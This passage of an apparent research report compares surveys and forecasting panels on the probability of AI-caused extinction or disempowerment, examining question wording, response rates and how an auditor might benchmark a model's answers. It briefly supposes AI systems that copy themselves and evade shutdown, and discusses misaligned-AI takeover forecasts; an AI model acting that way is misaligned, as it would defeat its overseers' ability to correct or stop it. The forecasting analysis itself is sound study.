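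The doubling of the median also makes the effect look bigger than it is, because the median is as crude a measure here as it was for the rise between 2023 and 2024. The share of people who gave at least 10% rose only from 47% to 51%. With groups of this size, a four-point gap would appear by chance about one time in ten even if the wording made no difference. The 2022 survey also had medians of 5% for the general version and 10% for loss of control, which makes chance a less likely explanation, although only 149 and 162 people answered, respectively. There is good evidence that respondents did not lower their answers for the narrower event, as they should have, but only moderate evidence that they raised them.

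The hundred-year version drew lower answers, as expected. The median stayed at 5%, but the share of people who gave at least 10% was six points lower than for the general version, a gap that would appear by chance only about one time in a hundred. So respondents, as a group, do seem to place some of the risk more than a century away. A commenter on *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considered it logically possible but far-fetched that much of the risk lies so far off. It is less far-fetched for people who expect powerful AI later. If they expect it around 2047, a century leaves plenty of time for things to go wrong, but if they think about occupations and expect full automation around 2116, most of the danger could easily come after the hundred years are over.

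The "extremely bad" question had the same median as the general version but a much lower mean, 9% for an extremely bad outcome compared with 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment. One would expect a higher mean, because extinction is only one example of an extremely bad outcome and respondents also had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which should make a catastrophe more likely.

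The form of the answer may explain this. A respondent who gives 40% to an extremely bad outcome can see that only 60% is left for the other four, whereas in the general version respondents give only one number. Seeing the remainder would mainly reduce high answers, which affect the mean but have little effect on the median. Alternatively, some respondents might think that AI well short of high-level machine intelligence could wipe people out, or, as a commenter on the LessWrong post suggested, some may regard severe disempowerment as good.

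Grace and colleagues note that the medians are close and suggest that most of the extremely bad outcomes people imagined involved extinction or something equivalent. The means make this less convincing. Grace concedes in the AI Impacts FAQ that it is unclear what respondents had in mind. Some wrote in dangers other than extinction, and in her experience AI researchers often seem to worry more about other things. She warns that shortening "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to "extinction" can mislead, particularly if "extinction" and "disempowerment" make people think of different causes.

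### Answers in the form "1 in X"

In their 2023 report on the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, Karger and colleagues described an experiment with a larger effect than any in the AI Impacts surveys. The experiment's participants were members of the public with college degrees. Some of them saw examples of rare events and their odds, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their answers were lower by a factor of almost a million than those of people who were asked the question differently. A millionfold reduction would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

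The people who gave low answers saw both the examples and the unusual format, so either could be responsible. The lightning example is a strong hint, because someone who feels that human extinction must be less likely than a death by lightning will answer below 1 in 300,000 whatever they would have said otherwise. A list of more common misfortunes might have lowered answers much less. The format matters too, because people who think in percentages tend to pick whole numbers, and the smallest above zero is 1%. With "1 in X", they can go from one in a thousand to one in a million by adding three zeros.

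If AI researchers reacted in the same way, the baseline would be in doubt. A model that answers 5% would match their estimate in one format and be almost a million times higher in the other. Grace gives several reasons to think that the effect does not apply to AI researchers.

Rounding a tiny probability to a whole number cannot produce 5%. A researcher who believes the probability is 0.0001%, and who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0% or 1%. Reading 5% as a clumsy way of writing a tiny number also fits poorly with the many answers of 10% or 50%. It would be strange if those respondents were also trying to write tiny numbers, and just as strange if they meant what they wrote while hardly anybody truly held a view near 5%.

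She also notes that, as far as she knows, researchers have observed this extreme and surprising effect only once, and that even if it were common, the low answers would not necessarily be better. She would expect the effect to show up outside surveys too. People who think about AI risk for a long time come across the odds of other rare events, so if such comparisons permanently lowered estimates, these people should have cut theirs drastically. Instead, the 2023 respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9%, while those who had thought little about them gave 5%.

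Grace and colleagues add that knowledge of the subject and quantitative training may protect researchers from such large swings. That is reasonable but hard to rely on, because the same researchers gave dates decades apart when asked about occupations instead of tasks.

Her first two arguments work well against the idea that researchers hold tiny probabilities and report them badly. They are weaker against the possibility that many researchers have no particular probability in mind until asked, and then build one from whatever the question provides. Such a person might sincerely answer 5% to one question and one in a million to the other, without rounding. The argument from people who have thought longer is relevant here, but people who were worried to begin with are also more likely to keep thinking about the subject. So the effect among researchers would probably be far smaller than a factor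 of a million, but it may not be zero. The organisers could measure it in the next round by giving a random tenth of respondents the lightning examples and the "1 in X" format.

The format would matter more to some ways of measuring a gap than to others. Grace thinks many of the 0% and 1% answers may mean tiny fractions of a percent, and notes that this makes no difference to the median and almost none to the mean. If a quarter of respondents wrote 1% and all of them meant zero, the mean would fall by only a quarter of a percentage point. The distinction matters much more to an auditor who compares probabilities as ratios, because 1% is 10,000 times one in a million.

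### Probabilities and worries

Some surveys ask whether people agree with a statement instead of asking for a probability. Grace and colleagues mention a 2022 survey that asked researchers who publish on computational linguistics whether they agreed that decisions by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of the 327 respondents, 36% agreed. "Plausible" is as vague here as it was in the Cybernews survey, so a person who puts the chance at 5% could honestly answer either way.

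*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London survey that ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. The survey asked researchers an open question, which is further removed from a probability: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who wrote an answer, 3.4% named existential risk, defined as the fear that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job loss (7.1%). O'Donovan and colleagues present the result as a corrective to the field of AI safety, which they think concentrates on long-term, speculative risks.

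The 3% is compatible with a median of 5% or 10%, because the share of researchers who name extinction as their main worry puts no limit on how probable they think it is. The gap therefore doesn't show that the AI Impacts figures are wrong, or that the two surveys reached very different people. Suppose that each of 100 researchers gives extinction a 10% chance and considers a flood of AI-generated misinformation almost certain. All 100 could truthfully name misinformation as their main worry. The median probability of extinction would then be 10%, and the share who named extinction would be zero.

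The open question also gives every worry a small share. Each person could name only one main worry, and the researchers sorted the answers into about 50 categories, so even the most common got just over a tenth. The sorting also separated fears that belong together under the AI Impacts wording. "Alignment and control", the worry that AI will not follow human values or stay under human control, got 4.0%, and "disempowerment" got 1.0%. Adding these to existential risk gives at most 8.4%, because the researchers could put one answer into as many as three categories. At 8.4%, the combined group would rank fourth, just behind misinformation.

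A researcher can believe there is a 5% chance that AI will end humanity and still worry more about fake news, because people do not generally worry in proportion to expected harm. They worry about things that they expect to see, that affect their work, or that they feel able to do something about. A smoker, for example, may worry more about a tax return than about cancer. A sceptic could still argue that perhaps the 5% was never a serious belief, since extinction far outweighs fake news when probability is multiplied by harm. The free-text answers are mild evidence that many researchers do hold their estimates loosely, which fits the earlier suspicion that some of them pick 5% because it is a small round number.

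Where the two surveys ask comparable questions, researchers give similar answers. In the London survey, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweigh or balance the risks, and 9% thought the risks outweigh the benefits. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and more respondents were seriously concerned about misinformation than about a powerful AI with badly set goals causing a catastrophe. The contrast between "3%" and "5% to 10%" comes mostly from comparing a share of people with a probability.

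O'Donovan and colleagues object to the probability question itself. They argue that it treats researchers as having privileged access to the future, sheds little light on the diversity and uncertainty within the field, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. A probability question does not show what else a person cares about, but it does show disagreement, as the distance between the quartiles in the AI Impacts surveys illustrates. Asking people about their greatest worry leaves out just as much, because their answers don't show how likely they think any of the dangers are.

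In the London survey, people's worries were related to what they thought was likely. About half the respondents (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, is inevitable. Of these, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. People who doubt that such AI is coming have little reason to worry about it. But they could still give a substantial probability in answer to a conditional question, such as the AI Impacts one that tells respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist.

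The response rate of the London survey also causes confusion, because two figures are in use. The researchers invited 99,516 people who had written preprints on AI, chosen at random from a larger list. Of these, 7,595 (7.6%) started the questionnaire, 5,318 (5.3%) completed it, and 4,260 (4.3%) both completed it and gave consent on the form at the start. The analysis included only this last group. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, whereas Grace uses 4% when she compares the survey with her own.

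Her comparison is a little unfair because the 15% that AI Impacts reports for 2023 counts everyone who answered at least one question and leaves out 1,607 invitations that failed to arrive. Dividing the number of people who finished by the number invited gives 13% for AI Impacts (2,650 of 20,066) and 5.3% for the London survey. AI Impacts' rate was still about two and a half times as high, probably in part because it paid people and the London researchers did not.

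### Asking a model the same question

To judge whether a model overstates the risk relative to researchers, an auditor has to ask it the same question the researchers were asked, because otherwise any gap may come from the wording. Suppose the auditor asks how likely it is that humans will lose control of AI and go extinct, and the model says 10%. That matches the median answer of the 2023 respondents who got that version, but it looks like a twofold exaggeration when compared with the 5% median for the general question.

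The wording should come from the original questionnaire, because paraphrases can change its meaning. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites the 69-year gap between the two dates in the 2023 AI Impacts survey as an example of a framing effect. But it describes high-level machine intelligence as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That is much easier to meet than the survey's definition, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than any worker. Under the easier definition, much of the gap could reflect a real difference between two events. An auditor who took the question from this review would be asking a model about an event for which the survey's respondents never gave a date.

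The form of the answer has to match as well. AI Impacts let people type any number. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the Harvard survey, reused the general question but offered ranges to choose from and added a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded". These two changes may account for part of the gap between its median and the researchers'. If an auditor gives a model ranges, examples of rare events, or a "1 in X" format, these may likewise account for part of any gap between the model's answer and the baseline.

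If a model is asked about the next decade, or the auditor leaves the period open and the model chooses one, its answer can't be compared with a median for all time. An auditor who wants a time limit should use the results of the hundred-year version, which had its own respondents.

Context is harder to reproduce. Before respondents reached the extinction-or-disempowerment question near the end of the survey, they had read a definition of high-level machine intelligence and considered how well or badly it might turn out. A model asked only that question has not had this preparation. AI Impacts has published the complete list of questions from 2022, but the file doesn't show the page breaks or each person's path through the questionnaire. The auditor can ask the model the earlier questions too, or at least check whether doing so changes the answer.

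It also helps to ask the model every version of the question several times, each time in a new conversation. If its answers range from 3% to 12% depending on the version, the auditor can conclude very little from a five-point gap between the model and the baseline. For the London survey, the auditor could likewise ask the model what one thing most worries it about AI, sort the replies into the survey's categories, and compare the shares. A model that usually answers "misinformation" resembles the London respondents, but this doesn't show whether it understates the probability of extinction.

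Copying the questionnaire exactly doesn't remove the inconsistency in the researchers' own answers. Their 2023 medians were 5% for extinction or disempowerment from any AI cause and 10% for the part that comes from loss of control. A model whose answers obey the rules of probability can't match both, and if it matches one, it must miss the other by at least a factor of two. The same problem affects dates, since no consistent forecaster would expect machines to do every task by 2042 but every occupation only by 2098. An auditor who uses a single version won't notice this, and one who uses several has to decide whether to mark a model down for being more consistent than the researchers.

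## Forecasting tournaments and structured expert panels

Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys did not have to defend their answers to each other or reconsider them after hearing the others' answers. Forecasting tournaments and structured expert panels add these steps to try to get better estimates. Their organisers choose participants for their record of accuracy or knowledge of the subject, ask for written reasons, let participants dispute each other's arguments, and then let them revise their answers. This should help if first answers are careless or rest on a misreading. But few people will give so much time, and those who do may be less typical of their field than people who fill in a paid questionnaire.

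### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI, and the others worked on biological, nuclear or climate risks or on long-run threats in general. The tournament had 59 main questions. Many required forecasts for several dates, which is presumably why the institute later counted 172 questions.

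*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a tournament with four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate online groups. Next they merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone forecast again after the mixed groups had argued. In the last stage, participants could revise their forecasts further. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. Each team also wrote a summary of its members' main arguments, and the organisers gave prizes for good explanations, which rewarded participants for helping others forecast well.

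It is hard to reward accuracy when the outcome won't be known until 2100. For questions about dates after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict what the superforecasters and the experts will answer, and score better the closer they get. The organisers hoped that trying to guess a careful group's considered view would make participants think carefully themselves. But a high score directly shows only that a participant can predict what others believe.

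### Extinction and catastrophe by 2100

These were the median forecasts for AI:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone or leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive ("extinction") | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years ("catastrophe") | 2.13% | 12% |

The experts' estimates were about eight times as high for extinction and between five and six times as high for catastrophe. A model that gives a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 overstates the risk nearly threefold against the lower baseline and understates it threefold against the experts' baseline.

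Neither event covers disempowerment. The teams' most common argument against extinction was that killing all but 5,000 people would be extraordinarily difficult. One team pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara, and several doubted that an AI would have any reason to hunt down remote tribes that posed no threat to it. These are decent arguments against extinction, but they don't apply to disempowerment, since an AI that had taken control could leave the tribes alone. A superforecaster could therefore consistently give 0.38% here and a much higher figure on the extinction-or-disempowerment question.

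The superforecasters gave low estimates but still took the risk from AI seriously. They thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction by 2100, although they thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely to cause a catastrophe. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity, both groups gave AI the largest share.

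### Four months of argument

The debate hardly changed participants' estimates. The institute's full report, *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023), describes "minimal convergence of beliefs" over the tournament. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues 2025) reports that neither side materially moved the other, even though participants had four months and an incentive to share their best arguments. This result needs an explanation, because one would expect the estimates of two people who reason well and exchange all their evidence to move closer together.

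Fatigue may partly explain why disagreements persisted in the tournament, and many of them may never have been properly discussed. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, wrote in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that discussion reached sharply diminishing returns after a couple of weeks, though the persuasion phases lasted nearly three months. He thought the organisers should have concentrated on a few important questions, such as how suddenly AI would pass from human to superhuman ability, instead of spreading people over 59. Other participants recalled that only some members of their teams joined the discussion, and that a few answers made no sense, such as a higher probability for an event by 2030 than by 2050. About half the experts dropped out before the end, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters.

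Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation. People tend to look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when their forecasts won't be checked in their lifetime. As evidence, they note that the participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were. This counts somewhat against the experts' 3%. But the worried participants would make the same pattern of forecasts if they were right, since someone who believes that AI will become dangerous only once it surpasses humans should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Their overestimate of other people's worry is harder to excuse, although it shows that they misjudged their colleagues, which doesn't necessarily mean they know little about AI.

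### Looking for the source of the disagreement

The institute followed up with a smaller project, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 participants in two camps. The concerned camp, all domain experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical camp, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The two camps searched for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's minds about the larger risk.

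They did not find a strong crux. Learning the answer to one of the best was expected to narrow the gap between the camps, about twenty percentage points, by only about one point. Even a highly relevant question can be a weak crux if one camp thinks the worrying answer is unlikely. A sceptic might become far more worried if AI systems learned to copy themselves and evade shutdown, but see only a 2% chance of this happening by 2030. That sceptic expects to reach 2030 with much the same opinion as before. The camps were closer on whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within a thousand years. The sceptics gave this a median probability of 30%, and the concerned participants 40%. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether disaster could come this century, and how bad it would be.

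Answers to a survey after the 2022 tournament show how much depends on when powerful AI arrives. It asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or that transforms the world as profoundly, had arrived by 2070. The medians, from the 78 superforecasters and 21 to 23 AI experts who answered, were:

| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
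|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

When both groups assumed that AGI arrives, the superforecasters' estimate rose more than fourfold and the experts' threefold, but the experts' estimate was still six times as high. Disagreement about when AGI will arrive therefore explains some of the gap, but not most of it. Extending the period to 2200 narrows the gap to slightly more than a factor of two, which fits the finding that the two groups agree more about the distant future.

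The superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 13%, and the chance of extinction if that happened at 1%. Multiplying the two gives 0.13%, more than half of their 0.225% estimate of extinction. Multiplying medians is a rough procedure, because the median person on one question may not be the median person on the other. Still, their low estimate rested partly on a forecast that powerful AI was unlikely to arrive soon, and that forecast is beginning to be testable.

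### The record of superforecasters on AI

Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate on the 38 questions that now have outcomes, but not on the ones about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the probabilities each group had given to the results that AI systems actually achieved:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
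| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters gave these four results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from the experts.

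The experts gave the Olympiad result a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%. On that result alone, someone who had been undecided between the two groups should favour the experts as guides to AI progress by almost 4 to 1. The evidence from all four results is probably much closer to 4 to 1 than to the roughly 65 to 1 produced by multiplying their ratios. Multiplying treats the results as independent, but they all depended on how fast the same kind of AI system improved, so a group that misjudged that would get all four wrong.

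The experts may also have done better on AI due more to enthusiasm for their field than to insight, because AI happened to advance quickly. In climate technology, the experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters, but they were further from the truth. The median expert forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster forecast $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50.

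Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did not beat two mechanical rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. Predicting no change would also have been correct about AI catastrophe so far, and would remain correct until the first catastrophe.

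Skill at forecasting short-term questions may not carry over to existential risk. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warned before the tournament began that existential risk is poorly suited to such contests, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good early indicators of distant outcomes are hard to find. People who forecast elections and prices can start from how often similar events happened before and correct their habits as results come in, but nobody can do either for extinction by AI.

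Forecasts are harder to check when the probabilities are very small. One forecaster might put each of 100 unrelated dangers at 0.38% and another might put each at 3%. The chance that none of them happens is about two in three if the first forecaster is right and about one in twenty if the second is. It would therefore take roughly a hundred such dangers to begin to tell which forecaster is right. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that mostly had probabilities well away from zero, so their record is little evidence of whether they can distinguish a one-in-thirty chance from a one-in-three-hundred chance.

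Some people take the reciprocal scores as further support for the low estimates. In both groups, participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction. The best-scoring fifth of superforecasters had a median of 0.088% for extinction by 2100, less than a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. However, superforecasters outscored experts only at predicting other superforecasters, not at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small social circle whose members have discussed forecasts with each other for years, and the scores may reflect only that.

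Skilled forecasters don't all agree with the tournament's superforecasters either. Samotsvety, a team with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no other catastrophe happened first. A takeover might leave most people alive, so this estimate isn't directly comparable with the superforecasters' 0.38% or 2.13%, though the gap looks too wide for definitions alone to explain. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* discusses which forecasts to prefer. The tournament had many more forecasters than Samotsvety's 13, and its scoring rewarded accuracy, but Samotsvety's members may have thought about AI for longer and known more about the technology.

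The superforecasters' estimates remain a useful baseline because most superforecasters have not built their careers on AI risk. Among them, 9% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 42% of the experts. Their forecasting record is a good reason to trust them over experts on next year's inflation, but it does not justify giving them more weight than experts on AI, where the results so far slightly favor the experts.

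### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The tournament's forecasts date from October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. For newer forecasts, the institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which answers questions about AI every month. The panel began in June 2025 and is due to run until 2028. At its launch it had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry (20 of them at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia), 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions. In the first three rounds the four expert groups gave similar forecasts, which is a little surprising because economists have a reputation as sceptics and industry staff as enthusiasts.

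Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the eighth round of forecasts, collected from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Participants forecast AI's overall impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, and the superforecasters' answers were almost identical. Among people who had also answered in the first round, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, while the public's hardly changed.

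The scale measures the size of AI's impact, not whether it is good or bad. An AI that cured most diseases and one that ended humanity might both belong at level 10, so an 11% chance of level 10 is not an 11% chance of doom. When the institute asked about AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected it to be somewhat or very positive, compared with 42% of the public. Majority optimism is compatible with a substantial risk of catastrophe, as the AI Impacts surveys also found.

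The panel's forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ sharply from those of 2022. This time, AGI meant a commercial AI system that outperforms a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

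Half of 80% is 40%, so these superforecasters see roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2047, whereas those in the tournament gave 13% by 2070. The 2022 definition was stricter, because it required AI to replace physical labour too or have an equally profound effect, and the two groups of superforecasters are not all the same people. Still, it is hard to attribute the whole difference to wording. Combining the 2022 superforecasters' 1% chance of extinction given AGI with a 40% chance of AGI, instead of their 13%, raises the extinction risk from AGI from 0.13% to 0.4%. That is still far below the experts' estimates, so revising the dates would not by itself bring superforecasters and experts into agreement. But an auditor who uses 0.38% as the superforecasters' current opinion is relying on a view of AI progress that superforecasters seem to have abandoned.

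On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster AI progress than experts do. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimates the length of the software tasks that a system completes 80% of the time, based on how long they take a human expert. The median superforecaster expects AI to reach eight-hour tasks in 2028, and the median expert in 2030. Both groups may be underestimating the pace of progress. When the forecasting round opened, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.5 hours among superforecasters and 3.4 among experts. Before the round closed, METR had published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

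An earlier result from the panel shows how such forecasts can be misreported. The institute first reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI outcompetes any software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks, and a 28% chance to a slow one. But it had asked experts what percentage of panellists would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality, and readers objected that this is different from asking for the chance of each scenario. A scenario can be the closest match without coming true in every detail, and the share of panellists expected to choose it is not the probability that it will be the closest match. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of colleagues to see it as rapid, would have answered 23% for the rapid scenario.

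The institute accepted the criticism and now reports that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The 2026 question about AGI avoids the problem by asking for the probability that a majority will agree. But the 23% circulated as a probability. A model that put the chance of rapid progress at 23% would therefore appear to match the experts, even though nobody had measured what probability they gave it.

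### The MIT Delphi study

In the Delphi method, an older way of combining expert judgement, people answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the others' answers and reasons before each new round. Anonymity is meant to stop participants from deferring to whoever is most senior. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the method in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* with 272 experts from 37 countries. The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

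The researchers, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, divided the dangers of AI into 24 categories, from discrimination and fraud to weapons and misaligned AI. Participants rated only the categories they said they knew about, so each category had between 34 and 163 raters. For each category they rated, participants spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm between 2025 and 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once assuming that governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

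On average, the experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm in 18 of the 24 categories if everyone carries on as now. The highest averages were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18.0% for the concentration of power. With precautions, five categories still exceeded 10% and all 24 were at least 5%. These estimates seem very high next to the tournament's forecasts for 2030, which ranged from 0.01% to 0.35% for a catastrophe caused by AI.

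The definition of catastrophe accounts for a large part of the difference. The Delphi study counted harm as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy. The tournament required about 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it during testing, because some AI risks already cause more damage than that each year. If losses add up over the five years, a type of fraud that costs $21 billion a year would count as a catastrophe by 2030.

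Some of the results make sense only on this reading. Participants gave false or misleading information a 12.8% chance of catastrophic harm, and environmental harm a 12% chance even with precautions. Hardly anyone thinks that either is likely to kill a tenth of humanity by 2030. Participants gave one probability for deaths, financial losses and damage to institutions together, so the data don't show how much each contributes. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people may have pictured different kinds of harm, and that "authoritarian lock-in" might be as bad as 100 million deaths, although it has the same severity level as one million deaths.

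The 21.5% therefore doesn't give a probability of extinction, or even a useful limit on one. Extinction would count as catastrophic under the rubric, so a consistent expert's estimate of extinction by 2030 from the same cause can't exceed their estimate of catastrophe, but it could be ten thousand times smaller. Combining the categories doesn't work either. If 18 dangers each had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because one disaster could belong to several categories and the same conditions could cause many kinds of disaster.

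Definitions only partly explain the high numbers. The participants are specialists in AI risk, and some nominated themselves. They rated the dangers they had chosen to study, which are probably the ones that worry them most. The published figures are also means instead of medians. Saeri and colleagues mention most of these problems, and note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. They also describe their results as consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but that would allow a platform forecast of 2% where the panel's estimate is 20%.

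Participants largely agreed about who is most vulnerable to AI risks and who is most responsible for them. Even after rounds of revision, though, they differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe, especially from misalignment and other dangers with no historical record. In the 2022 tournament, disagreement was also greatest where there was least evidence.

Press reports have already blurred the definition. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that experts see a 20% chance, within five years, of AI acquiring dangerous weapons capabilities or doing harm that "could kill millions". This omits the definition's financial and political routes. IDM, an Australian trade publication, gives the full definition but places the result beside a 3% chance of human extinction this century, which it attributes to the earlier tournament. Saeri and colleagues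 cite the same 3% as the forecasters' estimate, but it was the AI experts' median, and the superforecasters' median was about an eighth of that.

An auditor could still use the Delphi study as a baseline for what it measured by giving a model the same rubric and 24 categories and asking it to spread 100 points over the five levels. Marking a model down for putting the chance that AI will kill millions by 2030 below 20% would hold it to an estimate the panel never gave.

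## What AI safety researchers estimate

The Delphi panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, but it was not asked how likely AI is to end humanity. Three small surveys, with between 44 and 75 responses each, asked people who work on AI risk questions closer to that one. Their medians range from 10% to 30%, compared with 5% to 10% among machine-learning researchers in the AI Impacts surveys.

### Two surveys that disagree

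In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. According to *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey*, the first question was how likely it was that the future would be worth "drastically less than it could have been" because humanity had not done enough technical research on AI safety. The second was how likely the same outcome was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. *Existential risk from AI survey results* reports that 44 people (38%) replied. The median answer was 20% for the first question and 30% for the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

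Neither question mentions extinction or sets a time limit. A future in which people survive but permanently achieve very little would count, so the answers should be higher than an estimate of extinction alone. The answers still surprised people who knew the field. Before publishing the results, Bensinger invited readers to predict them in *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey*, and one reader forecast a median as low as 10% for the first question, half the actual figure.

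Answers to the second question varied greatly by employer. The five respondents who said they worked at MIRI averaged 80%, while those who said they worked at OpenAI averaged about 21%. Excluding the five MIRI respondents would lower the overall mean from 40% to about 35%. Excluding all MIRI staff might lower it further, because some of the 17 respondents who did not name an employer may also have worked there.

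Another survey from about the same time asked 75 respondents from an overlapping group for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI at any time. The median was 10% and the mean 23%. This is odd because the event was broader than the one in Bensinger's second question, which left out deliberate misuse of AI, yet the median was only a third as high.

Part of the threefold gap between the medians comes from who answered. MIRI staff made up 5 of the 27 people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey, but only 1 of 43 in the other. The answer format may also have mattered. Bensinger asked for a number, while the other survey offered a list that began at 0.0001% and had fourteen options below 10% but only two above 90%. Respondents could easily have taken that as a hint that low answers were normal. Bensinger's respondents may instead have leaned toward higher answers, since many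 knew that he thought the risk was high. Nobody can say how much each of these contributed, so the gap suggests that this group's opinion has not been measured precisely.

Respondents to the other survey also estimated the risk for the next 50 years alone. The median fell to 5% and the mean to 12%, so a model's estimate for the next few decades needs a different baseline from an estimate for all time.

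### The 2026 summit survey

The newest figures come from a February 2026 survey of people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in the field. The organisers asked for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

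The wording resembles the extinction-or-disempowerment question but doesn't mention AI, so extinction by nuclear war or a pandemic would count too. One respondent said that most of their probability came from indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. If a model gave extinction from AI a 9% chance, its estimate would be consistent with the second respondent's answer but would still appear to understate the risk against the 25% median.

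Half of the attendees also gave AGI at least an even chance of arriving by 2033. AGI here means AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs that existed in 2025. Attendees who expected it sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation between date and risk was weak (−0.25), so timing accounts for only about 6% of the variation in their risk estimates.

### Safety researchers beside their colleagues

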